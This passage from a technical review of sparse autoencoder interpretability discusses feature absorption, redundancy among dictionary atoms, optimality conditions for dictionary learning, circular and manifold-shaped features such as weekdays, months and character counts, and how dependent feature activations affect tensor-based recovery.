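The cosine requirement excludes little, since random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Most of the exclusions come from the projection requirement.

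Zhu and colleagues ran this test on eight layers across four models. On a scale where 0 means no absorption, TopK SAEs scored between 0.23 and 0.53 and AbsTopK SAEs between 0.20 and 0.47. Signed codes reduced absorption in six of the eight layers, but never by more than 0.07. This fits the worked example, where the merged atom gives a sparser code whether or not coefficients can be negative.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

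Leask and colleagues asked whether larger SAEs only split existing latents or also find new features. Using eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They called a latent novel if it lowered the reconstruction error, since it added information that the smaller SAE lacked. A latent that raised the error duplicated something already there, and they could then swap it in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

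The largest decoder cosine between an inserted latent and any latent of the smaller SAE predicted fairly well whether inserting it would reduce the error. For GPT-2, latents whose largest cosine was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. For two Gemma Scope SAEs the best cutoff was about 0.4, so a given cosine does not mean the same thing in every model.

Enlarging a dictionary adds missing features as well as splitting old ones. When each latent in an SAE with 1,536 latents was compared with those in an SAE with 768, the largest cosines formed a cluster of high values and a long tail of lower ones. One pair in the cluster had a cosine of 0.99 and fired on the same text, while a latent for "make sure" in the tail had no counterpart above about 0.3. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 fell below the cutoff of 0.7, and adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent.

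Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six atoms, two of which are active for each object. With nine atoms, it can represent each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active. This reduces the number of active atoms, as in the dog example, but colour and shape may be completely independent, so an SAE can merge features even where the data contain no hierarchy.

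To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. Each atom activated about four of the second SAE's 2,304 latents on average, and the resulting reconstructions explained 55 per cent of the atoms' variance. An atom for Albert Einstein, for example, split into latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The unexplained 45 per cent could contain structure that the second SAE missed.

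The stitching cosines compare atoms from different dictionaries, so they do not measure how crowded either dictionary is. For example, two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same ancestor can still be perpendicular to each other.

### Overlap within one dictionary

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured overlap within more than 600 SAEs. They counted two latents as redundant if their decoder atoms had a cosine above 0.7. They used signed cosines, so the count leaves out antipodal pairs. They also ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input.

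Redundancy is concentrated among the dominant latents. In the median SAE, a latent in the top quarter by dominance had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In standard ReLU SAEs, about 20 of the 100 most dominant latents belonged to redundant pairs, and the top 100 contained an average of 296 such pairs. Twenty latents can form at most 190 pairs, so redundancy must vary across these SAEs, with some containing large clusters of similar atoms.

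Zhang and Wang describe one cause, which they call sharding, where latents with similar decoder atoms fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have one of 0.21, and the latents fired together on 7 of the 366 tokens where at least one was active. On prompts where neither fired naturally, adding one atom to the activation changed the model's output in nearly the same way as adding the other. The SAE seems to use two latents for almost the same output direction.

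This pattern accounts for only part of the redundancy. On average, the two latents fired at mostly different positions in 21.5 per cent of the pairs with similar atoms. In another 15.3 per cent, one latent fired mostly where the other did, as it would in a hierarchy.

### Conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet

Dorrell derives conditions that any local optimum of dictionary learning must meet, whatever the training data. The analysis assumes an ideal encoder and uses the older SAE loss, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients.

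The dog example shows why separate atoms for a strict hierarchy are never a local optimum. If dogs and labradors have separate atoms at an angle θ, we can tilt the labrador atom slightly towards the dog atom by adding δ times the dog atom to it. On a labrador with coefficient 1, the dog coefficient can then fall by δ without changing the reconstruction. The tilt lengthens the labrador atom by about δ cos θ, and rescaling it to length one raises its coefficient by the same amount. The sum of the coefficients therefore falls by about δ(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless the two atoms coincide.

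If the labrador latent sometimes fires while the dog latent is off, the tilt has a cost. On those inputs it adds an unwanted amount of the dog atom, and the dog coefficient cannot go below zero to cancel it. The dictionary can compensate by raising the dog coefficient on every input and subtracting the same amount through the decoder's bias, but this increases the penalty. The original atoms withstand the tilt if

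1 − cos θ ≤ max(z) / mean(z),

where z is the labrador coefficient, the maximum covers inputs on which the dog latent is off, and the mean covers all inputs. In a strict hierarchy the right-hand side is zero, so the condition requires θ = 0.

Dorrell's general condition applies to all latents together. Each latent's coefficients are first normalised by subtracting their mean and dividing by the absolute value of the lowest result. If each latent is sometimes off, this turns a coefficient z into z/mean(z) − 1. For a chosen latent d, the vector of negative cosines between d's atom and every atom must then lie inside the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the normalised codes of inputs on which d is off. If d is the dog latent in a strict hierarchy, the labrador latent is off whenever d is off, so the labrador entry of every such code is −1 and the cosine between the two atoms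 must be 1.

Mutually exclusive latents meet the condition easily. Any arrangement of their atoms is allowed if, for each latent, the others are together active on no more than half of the inputs. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into a set of mutually exclusive latents, so Dorrell treats them as two ways to reach the same kind of solution. A related condition covers features that the dictionary omits. If the dictionary has a dog atom but no labrador atom, the optimum tilts the dog atom towards labradors, so even a parent atom that has not split may differ from the model's own direction for that feature.

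The condition is easier to satisfy than it first appears. Suppose the labrador latent is active on one token in a thousand, with a coefficient of about 1, so its mean is about 0.001. If the atoms are perpendicular, a single token with a coefficient of 0.001 and the dog latent off is enough to satisfy the condition. Absorption could still lower the total loss if exceptions are rare enough, but small changes to the dictionary would no longer lead to it.

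Dorrell tested a ReLU SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE produced 22 violating pairs on activations from layer 6 and 146 on activations from layer 4. So the SAE can fail the test when the data change, and its success on layer 8 is consistent with the theory. But it would pass both if the model had no strict hierarchies and if training had absorbed them.

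### Why a dense variable gets two latents

Dorrell solves the problem completely for data that vary along a single direction. Suppose a variable is spread evenly between −1 and 1. One non-negative latent can represent it only if the bias is −1, which makes the average coefficient 1. With two opposite latents, the bias can be 0, and the average coefficient falls to 0.5.

For exact reconstruction, the penalty is the total distance of the data from the bias, so the best bias is the median. If the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is at the minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are data on both sides of the median, and the optimum needs exactly two opposite latents. Each side contains at most half of the data, so neither latent should fire on more than half of the tokens. This agrees with the usual range of 10 to 50 per cent of tokens, although Sun and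 colleagues also cite reports of latents that fire on more than 50 per cent.

Any dense variable can therefore produce an antipodal pair, whether or not the model has two features along that axis. The SAE's activations can't show whether it does, because two latents with exactly opposite encoder directions and typical thresholds cannot fire on the same token. They look mutually exclusive even if the underlying features are not.

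The retraining experiment and Dorrell's analysis are compatible because they explain different parts of the pattern. The experiment shows that dense variation is present in the activations, so the axis, or at least the subspace containing it, comes from the model. Dorrell's analysis shows that non-negative codes are enough to explain the second atom. The analysis assumes the older penalty on coefficients, whereas Sun and colleagues found the pairs in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. A similar pressure probably exists there, because a single latent with its bias at the minimum would have to fire on almost every token, while both latents in a pair can be inactive near the median.

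It is harder to tell whether splitting and absorption come from the model or from the dictionary's training objective. The objective rewards both when features form a true hierarchy, and it also rewards merging independent features that are often active together. A latent for a breed or a blue square is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate direction for it.

### What happens with unlimited atoms

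Suppose an SAE reconstructs an input from two atoms with coefficients a and b. A single atom pointing along their weighted sum gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of at most a + b, by the triangle inequality. With unlimited atoms, the optimum therefore has one atom for each direction from the bias in which data lie, except that inputs very close to the bias need no atom. If the data vary continuously, almost every input has its own direction, so splitting need not stop at the model's features.

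Current SAEs are far from this limit. The largest GPT-2 SAE that Leask and colleagues studied has 98,304 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per latent. On average, 44 of its latents are active per input, the same as in their SAE with 6,144 latents, whereas at most one would be active in the limit. The ray result describes a tendency that strengthens as the dictionary grows, and it predicts little about the exact atoms in current SAEs.

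### Parallel atoms, crowding and harmless overlap

The table applies the Gram test to simple versions of these patterns, in which the model's own directions are perpendicular and of equal length.

| Pattern in the learned dictionary | Geometry | s₂ (order 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense antipodal pair | Parallel or nearly parallel atoms | 0 if exact; 0.32 at cosine −0.95 |
| Splitting into any number of breeds | Harmless overlap | 0.87 |
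| Absorption by one breed | Harmless overlap | 0.71 |
| Absorption by 10 or 100 breeds | Growing overlap with the parent | 0.43 or 0.17 |
| All combinations of colour and shape | Linear dependence, harmless at order 5 | 0.71 |
| Sharding at cosine 0.74 | Harmless overlap; parallel atoms if the cosine reaches 1 | 0.67 |
| One atom per ray of continuous data | Near-parallel atoms and crowded subspaces | Approaches 0 |

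Breeds that have split overlap only through their shared parent direction, so any two have a cosine of 0.5 and adding more breeds does no further damage. Absorption also keeps the parent atom. As the number of breeds grows, the average of their tensor squares gets closer to a multiple of the parent's tensor square, which slowly reduces the margin. A higher-order tensor increases the margin, which reaches 0.34 at order 9 with 100 breeds.

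The clusters Zhang and Wang found are less worrying than the word "redundancy" suggests. A group of atoms with a common cosine of 0.7 has an s₂ of 0.71, however many atoms it contains. Real clusters would be worse if their cosines were closer to 1 or if their atoms differed in only a few dimensions. We can't detect either condition by counting pairs with cosines above 0.7. An SAE that places many atoms along a curve would crowd them this way long before it had one atom for every input.

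A learned dictionary can have a low value even when the model's own directions are well placed. In the dog example, the true directions are perpendicular, and s₂ is 1 before the SAE merges anything. The example is difficult because labradors activate both features, which violates the theorems' independence assumption without changing any angle. The antipodal pairs are easier to correct for, because replacing each pair with one signed atom before running the Gram test would remove the failures that non-negative codes cause.

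## Circular and multidimensional features

So far, every feature has had its own direction, but some properties don't fit this scheme well. The days of the week form a cycle, and a character's position in a line of text can take any of a hundred or more values. Language models represent both along curves in low-dimensional subspaces, and an SAE has to approximate each curve with a set of directions. The atoms it learns may then depend mainly on how finely it divides the curve, in which case there may be no true dictionary to recover.

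### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which it is active. A feature with a two-dimensional vector may still consist of two simpler features. They therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

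- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
- The distribution is a mixture, in which b is zero on a fixed share of the inputs and non-zero on the rest. Their example is breed of dog, with one direction per breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

A feature distributed uniformly on a circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are dependent however the axes are rotated, because their squares always add up to the same number. It isn't a mixture, because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which have probability zero. But if the feature takes only seven equally spaced values on the circle, a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the probability, so the distribution is a mixture under a literal reading of the definition. Whether the days of the week form an irreducible feature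 therefore depends on how the model's activations are distributed between those seven points.

Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. One is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around some line.

### Circles for weekdays and months

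To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the atoms of trained SAEs by cosine similarity. For each group, they switched off all other latents and examined the reconstructions two dimensions at a time. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, each in the right order, and circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups when scored by the two measures. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which sets the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

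They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, close to chance, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not show that the model computes with it.

For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which each day or month sits at its proper angle. They moved the activation to another day's position in that plane and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried many radii and angles in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

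The plane from the SAE atoms worked nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits (the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities), compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When both planes were applied to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect.

These experiments show that two numbers are enough to specify the day to the model. The days could still differ in more than two dimensions, because seven points can differ in many directions and remain easy to tell apart when projected onto a plane.

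### A curve for character counts

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. These averages trace a twisting curve, and six principal components explain 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who used only probes could have mistaken the curve for a straight line.

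Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. Giving each count its own orthogonal dimension would be wasteful, but a single dimension would leave too little room to tell neighbouring counts apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions can separate them. A smooth curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold.

The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a variant of an SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of them respond to the character count, each over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two are active at a time, and interpolating between their atoms reproduces the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks at the atoms. Removing the subspace that contains the curve hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Moving the activation to a different count within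 the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

The finding extends to other models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports SAE latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models. In a small transformer, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* attributes a sudden improvement in line-break prediction to the formation of such a curve. Removing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed.

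The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares the curve in a language model with an idealised helix and finds an R² of only 0.18 over counts from 20 to 300. After training towards the helix, the model's average line-breaking error was 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after training on the task itself.

### Symmetries in language

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain both circles and twisting curves by how often words occur together. In ordinary text, how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on the interval between them. The table of these values for all twelve months then has the same row over and over, shifted by one place each time. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. Simple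 word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, so they give each month x the coordinates

a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), and so on,

where x runs from −1 to 1 over the year. The first two coordinates draw the circle, and the later ones, called higher harmonics, add ripples. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives a rippled open curve in the same way.

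Karkada and colleagues found this geometry in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model. The circle remained in the word embeddings even after they removed every sentence that mentions two months. Their explanation is that many other words also vary with the time of year, so the months' positions do not depend on months appearing together. The result agrees with the month circle that Prieto and colleagues obtained from word counts alone.

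The harmonics matter for recovery because they mean the months do not all lie in one plane. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. In that case, aₙ² is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²) when the points are closely spaced, where a larger σ means a slower decline in co-occurrence. For exactly twelve months, the main plane contains at most 63 per cent of the variance, when the decline is slowest, and the other 37 per cent is then spread over nine further dimensions. For seven weekdays, the same formula gives a maximum of 66 per cent in the main plane.

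### How an SAE tiles a circle

Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius one in a plane and that an SAE must reconstruct them with non-negative coefficients.

Two atoms cannot reconstruct every point on a circle, because their non-negative combinations fill only the wedge between them. If reconstruction were all that mattered, an SAE would need only three atoms, spaced 120° apart, because every point lies between two of them and those two reconstruct it exactly.

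The older SAE loss also penalises the sum of the coefficients. With N equally spaced atoms, each point uses its two nearest ones, and the average sum is

(N/π) tan(π/N).

The sum is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. It approaches 1, the value it would have with one atom for every direction, so each added atom lowers it by less than the one before. Researchers use the term "tiling" for this division of the circle into short arcs, each with its own atom.

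Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed it in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where they trained ReLU SAEs with this penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slowly until the SAEs had dozens of latents.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that the incentive to tile a subspace with extra atoms exists even when codes can be negative. The proof considers a feature whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and a dictionary whose d perpendicular atoms already span that subspace. A penalty of strength λ shrinks each coefficient by λ, so on many inputs the reconstruction falls short by λ along every axis. A new atom along the diagonal has an inner product of λ√d with this shortfall, while activating it adds only λ per unit to the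 penalty, so the total loss falls. The same holds for every other direction in the subspace that isn't already an axis, if λ is small enough. The proof covers only the penalty on coefficients, so it does not show that a TopK SAE must tile.

A second theorem in the paper concerns the number of active atoms, and applies to any decoder. Suppose a feature's activations have length t and fill at least a small patch of directions in a d-dimensional subspace. If at most k atoms may be active, with k less than d, then keeping the error below ε on every input requires at least

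C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. For a circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, so a tenth of the error takes ten times as many atoms. For a six-dimensional feature with two active atoms, the exponent is 2, and the same improvement takes a hundred times as many. Once k reaches d, a set of d atoms reconstructs everything exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments with artificial features show that this change can be abrupt. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents per input spread each 16-dimensional feature over 31.8 atoms on average. With 32 active latents, that average rose to 646.8, while the average for four-dimensional features stayed near eight. Both 31.8 and eight are about twice the features' dimensions, as expected if the SAE used an opposite pair of atoms for each axis.

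The bound is less worrying for the character counts. Their curve spans six dimensions but is itself one-dimensional, since a count is a single number. If one atom is active at a time, the number of atoms needed along a smooth curve grows only like 1/ε, whatever the dimension of the space around it. If points are interpolated between two active neighbours, the number grows roughly like 1/√ε. This is why ten atoms can cover 150 counts so well.

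### Captured, shattered or diluted

An SAE could represent each multidimensional feature without tiling it, by using a small set of atoms that span the feature's subspace and activate together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this capture. It distinguishes capture from shattering, in which separate atoms cover separate regions, and from dilution, in which many overlapping atoms jointly represent the feature and no small group represents all of it.

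The first experiment used a TopK SAE on 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. With very few active latents the manifolds shattered, and with too many they were diluted. The SAE captured them best with about four active latents, so capture depends on a setting that researchers normally choose for other reasons.

The second test used layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B and five kinds of SAE, each with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. For concepts such as age, temperature, colour and weekday, Bhalla and colleagues added atoms one at a time and measured how much of the concept's manifold each set could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. Individual latents still responded most strongly to particular regions of a manifold, such as different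 weekdays. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and fired once a decade, while others responded to the decade. An SAE can therefore describe a year by two discrete properties even though the years lie along a smooth curve.

Dalili and Mahdavi found the months similarly scattered in an SAE for Mistral 7B. Of the 77 latents selected for responding to month names, the 12 most important supplied only 28 per cent of the total activation. They propose replacing single atoms with small groups and counting active groups instead of active atoms. In their grouped SAE for the same model, two groups supplied 67 per cent, and the months formed a complete ring within one of them. On GPT-2, a classifier given the code of one six-atom group identified the specific weekday, month, colour or other item 86 per cent of the time. The best ordinary SAE reached 69 per cent with up to six latents,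 although it reconstructed the activations slightly better.

Dilution also makes manifolds hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of grouping latents that belong to the same manifold. Cosine similarity between the latents' atoms, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, was among the methods that failed. Statistics of which latents fire together worked better. The comparison used only three manifolds with three latents each, but it suggests that Engels and colleagues could have missed many multidimensional features. They did not know why they had found so few interpretable ones.

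### What manifolds do to larger SAEs

If tiling always lowers the loss, one common manifold could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model how latents are allocated, assuming that the i-th most common feature appears with probability proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on a manifold tiled by n latents falls like n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only like N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so an ever smaller share of the latents goes to new features. In one simulation with α = 0.5, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

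A circle is too simple to absorb latents without limit. The extra penalty computed above falls as 1/N², so β is 2. For a manifold with D intrinsic dimensions, meaning it takes D numbers to specify a point on it, the same reasoning gives a β of about 2/D. At α = 0.5, only manifolds with more than four intrinsic dimensions would absorb latents without limit. Nobody has measured α or β for a real model's features, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

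One reason for optimism is that the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early when the artificial activations also varied in length. The likely cause is the ReLU encoder, which compares a projection with a fixed threshold. A latent that responds to points within 15° of its direction at radius 1 responds to points within 61° at radius 2, and to none at radius 0.5, so it cannot pick out a narrow range of angles. The cones that Engels and colleagues found vary in length in this way. But a TopK encoder compares latents with one another, so longer activations do not widen a latent's range of angles in the same way, and the result may not carry over to TopK SAEs.

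*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from real models. It fits scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted how quickly the error fell as the SAE grew, even on layers left out of the fit, where depth alone did not predict it. In SAEs trained on 150 artificial manifolds, intrinsic dimension determined how fast the error fell, as the 2/D estimate would suggest, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. The evidence from Gemma is weaker because most layers have SAEs of only two sizes, and because the measurements describe a layer's activations as a whole. A high intrinsic dimension could therefore come from one complicated feature or from many simple ones active together.

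### One feature or several

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguishes the claim that each feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features add together and become more intense when scaled. Discussions of linear features often merge the two, but a circle can satisfy the second without the first. Each point on the circle defines a ray with a fixed meaning, so the circle can also be described as a collection of one-dimensional features, though the collection is infinite and no ray is privileged over its neighbours. Olah suggests using continuity to choose between these descriptions. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single two-dimensional feature.

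Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's activations for plain mentions of weekdays cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. The phrase "very late on Monday" moves the activation towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" moves it towards Sunday.

Seven one-dimensional features could produce the same result. "Very late on Monday" might activate Monday strongly and Tuesday weakly, which would place it on the straight line between the points for those two days instead of on the arc. Halfway between neighbouring weekdays, that line is only 10 per cent closer to the centre than the arc, and for months the difference is 3 per cent. Since the radius also varies with intensity, the two accounts cannot be distinguished by plotting the plane. A better test would use the dimensions outside the plane, because the rippled curve that Karkada and colleagues describe leaves the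 span of the two neighbouring atoms, while any mixture of those atoms stays within it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case for one-dimensional features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a finite dictionary generates every activation with at most K active atoms, and that every set of 2K atoms is far from linear dependence. They prove that if the codes are varied enough, no smaller dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly without sometimes using at least 2K active atoms. The theory also predicts that SAEs of different sizes share many features. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features found with 4,000 latents reappeared at all five larger sizes, up to 131,000.

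This persistence is good evidence against the view that SAE features are mostly arbitrary, but it does not settle what a curve is. Gurnee and colleagues report that their character-count latents also reappear in dictionaries of different sizes. Their curve has two ends, and the latents' ranges widen along it. These asymmetries, which a perfectly symmetric circle lacks, may lead an SAE to put its atoms in the same places each time.

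Under Peng and colleagues' assumption, any seven atoms must be linearly independent if K is at least 4, so the seven weekdays cannot lie in a plane. The same applies to the twelve months if K is at least 6. On this theory, a circle can only be a two-dimensional projection of atoms that extend in other directions. The harmonics predicted from language statistics extend the atoms in this way, so the theory of atomic features and the symmetry account are compatible here.

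*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the opposite view, concluding that multidimensional geometries are "highly prevalent" in language models. The autoencoders' latents are quadratic functions of the activation, so a single latent can respond to a whole ellipsoid in several dimensions. Latents that combine several directions gave lower reconstruction error. Autoencoders trained with different geometric assumptions learned different dictionaries, but these covered the same subspace. One would expect this if the language model determines the subspace but not the axes within it, although the rotation problem could have the same effect on one-dimensional features that are active together.

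A recovery theorem applies only if there is a true dictionary to recover, which depends on how much of the circle the model uses. If it uses seven weekday positions and little else, a dictionary with seven atoms exists, and an SAE can succeed or fail at recovering it. If it uses every position on the circle, no finite dictionary with independent coefficients exists, and the number of atoms depends on how much error is acceptable. For weekdays and months, activations cluster at the corners, so a finite dictionary is a reasonable description of most tokens. A finite dictionary is much less plausible for character counts. Probes for the count are typically off by about five characters, so the model does not seem to represent 150 separate values, and nothing about the curve makes ten the correct number of atoms.

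### Seven weekdays and twelve months

Suppose the finite description is right and the weekdays are seven atoms in a plane. A plane can hold at most q + 1 atoms, so the weekdays need q = 6 and a tensor of order 13. Twelve months would need q = 11 and order 23, but evenly spaced months include opposite pairs, such as January and July, which fail the Gram test at every order.

Merging each pair of opposite months into one signed atom is mostly harmless, because a token rarely refers to two months at once. The six merged atoms need only q = 5, which requires a tensor of order 11. If opposite months are equally common, their odd moments cancel and the order must be 12.

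The harmonics change these results completely. The table uses the model of Karkada and colleagues with the slowest decline in co-occurrence, which puts as much variance as possible in the main plane. Each atom is measured relative to its group's average. The last column gives the lowest order at which simultaneous diagonalisation works.

| Atoms | s₂ (order 5) | Lowest order |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays in a plane | 0 | 13, with s₆ = 0.33 |
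| Twelve months in a plane | 0 | None |
| Twelve months in a plane, opposite pairs merged | 0 | 11 or 12, with s₅ = 0.43 |
| Seven weekdays with harmonics | 0.77 | 5 |
| Twelve months with harmonics | 0.70 | 5 |

With harmonics, opposite months have a cosine of −0.51 instead of −1, and both groups pass at order 5 with a comfortable margin.

For the character-count curve, the result depends on how many atoms an SAE uses. In six dimensions, the limit at q = 2 (order 5) is 21 atoms, so the ten that Gurnee and colleagues found are within it. Using one atom for each of the 150 counts would exceed the limit of 126 at q = 4 and require a tensor of order 11. Neighbouring atoms would also be nearly parallel.

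Which rows of the table apply to a model depends on the cosines between the months. Researchers would have to compute these from the full activations, because a two-dimensional plot cannot show them.

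## When features do not activate independently

The Gram test shows whether an algorithm can split a tensor with one term per atom. Activations produce such a tensor only if the coefficients are independent, and features of text often depend on one another, as when a token about labradors is also about dogs. The random shift in the smoothed theorems moves the atoms but does not change this dependence.

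### The cross terms

Take two features with directions d₁ and d₂, and shift their coefficients z₁ and z₂ to have mean zero. Write κ₁₁₂₂ for the joint cumulant of z₁, z₁, z₂ and z₂, and similarly for other combinations. For a direction u, let a = ⟨d₁, u⟩ and b = ⟨d₂, u⟩. The fourth cumulant of the projection ⟨x, u⟩ is then

κ₁₁₁₁a⁴ + 4κ₁₁₁₂a³b + 6κ₁₁₂₂a²b² + 4κ₁₂₂₂ab³ + κ₂₂₂₂b⁴.

Independent coefficients would leave only the a⁴ and b⁴ terms. The other three are cross terms. The definition of the fourth cumulant in *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) subtracts three products of second moments from the fourth moment, which gives

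κ₁₁₁₂ = E[z₁³z₂] − 3E[z₁²]E[z₁z₂],

κ₁₁₂₂ = E[z₁²z₂²] − E[z₁²]E[z₂²] − 2E[z₁z₂]²,

and κ₁₂₂₂ follows by swapping the two features.

In the tensor, κ₁₁₂₂ multiplies the sum of all six arrangements of two copies of d₁ and two of d₂, such as d₁ ⊗ d₂ ⊗ d₁ ⊗ d₂. If the atoms are not parallel, no weighted sum of their fourth powers can reproduce these terms. Two other directions usually can't either, because a symmetric fourth-order tensor in a plane has five distinct entries and two terms have only four adjustable numbers, an angle and a weight for each.

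For any number of features, the tensor is

T = Σ κᵢⱼₖₗ dᵢ ⊗ dⱼ ⊗ dₖ ⊗ dₗ,

where the κ values depend only on the codes. A random shift changes every d and no κ. Independent noise in the coefficients would not help, because it adds only to the terms with four equal indices. More data would not help either, since the cross terms belong to the exact tensor. The recovery theorem would have to treat them as part of its error tensor, and they are usually far larger than the errors it tolerates.

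Coefficients can be uncorrelated and still produce cross terms. In *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) consider independent variables with mean zero and variance one, all multiplied by the same random factor τ. The products are uncorrelated, but their cross term κ₁₁₂₂ equals the variance of τ². This could happen in a language model if all features became stronger or weaker together from one token to the next. Mesters and Zwiernik also quote the general result that coefficients are independent exactly when every cumulant tensor of the code is diagonal (has no cross terms), so any dependence produces a cross term at some order.

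### A parent that is always active with its child

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the dog feature p is active on 1 per cent of tokens and the perpendicular labrador feature c on 0.1 per cent, always together with p, and that every active coefficient is 1. The parent's own cumulant, κ₁₁₁₁, is then 0.0093. The child's own cumulant and the three cross cumulants all lie between 0.00093 and 0.00099, so the cross terms are about as large as the term that would reveal the child.

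Four nearly equal values are what the expansion of (p + c)^⊗4 would produce. The tensor is therefore approximately

0.009 p^⊗4 + 0.001 (p + c)^⊗4,

with each coefficient correct to within 8 per cent. The ordinary fourth moment, without any subtraction, equals this sum exactly.

A decomposition into two terms thus returns directions close to p and (p + c)/√2, but not c. The second is the merged atom that an SAE learns through feature absorption, although here no sparsity penalty favours it. Nothing in the result indicates a problem, because the two returned atoms pass the Gram test at order 5 with an s₂ of 0.71. They correctly describe the data as two mutually exclusive kinds of token, labradors and other dogs. Shifting p and c slightly would only shift the merged atom with them.

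If the two coefficients vary separately, labrador activations spread over the wedge between p and c. Each direction in the wedge contributes its own term to the tensor, so the tensor generally has no exact decomposition into two terms.

### Relaxing independence

Recovery does not require independence. Mesters and Zwiernik prove that a single diagonal tensor of order three or higher can be enough. They also allow cross terms in which every index appears an even number of times, which covers the example with a common factor. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) extends identifiability, for generic cumulants, to conditions as weak as pairwise mean independence. Under this condition, knowing one coefficient does not change the expected value of another.

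The parent and child features violate even this condition, because learning that c is active raises the expected value of p's coefficient from 0.01 to 1. Mesters and Zwiernik also assume as many features as dimensions. They first rescale the data so that only a rotation remains unknown, which is impossible when D is overcomplete.

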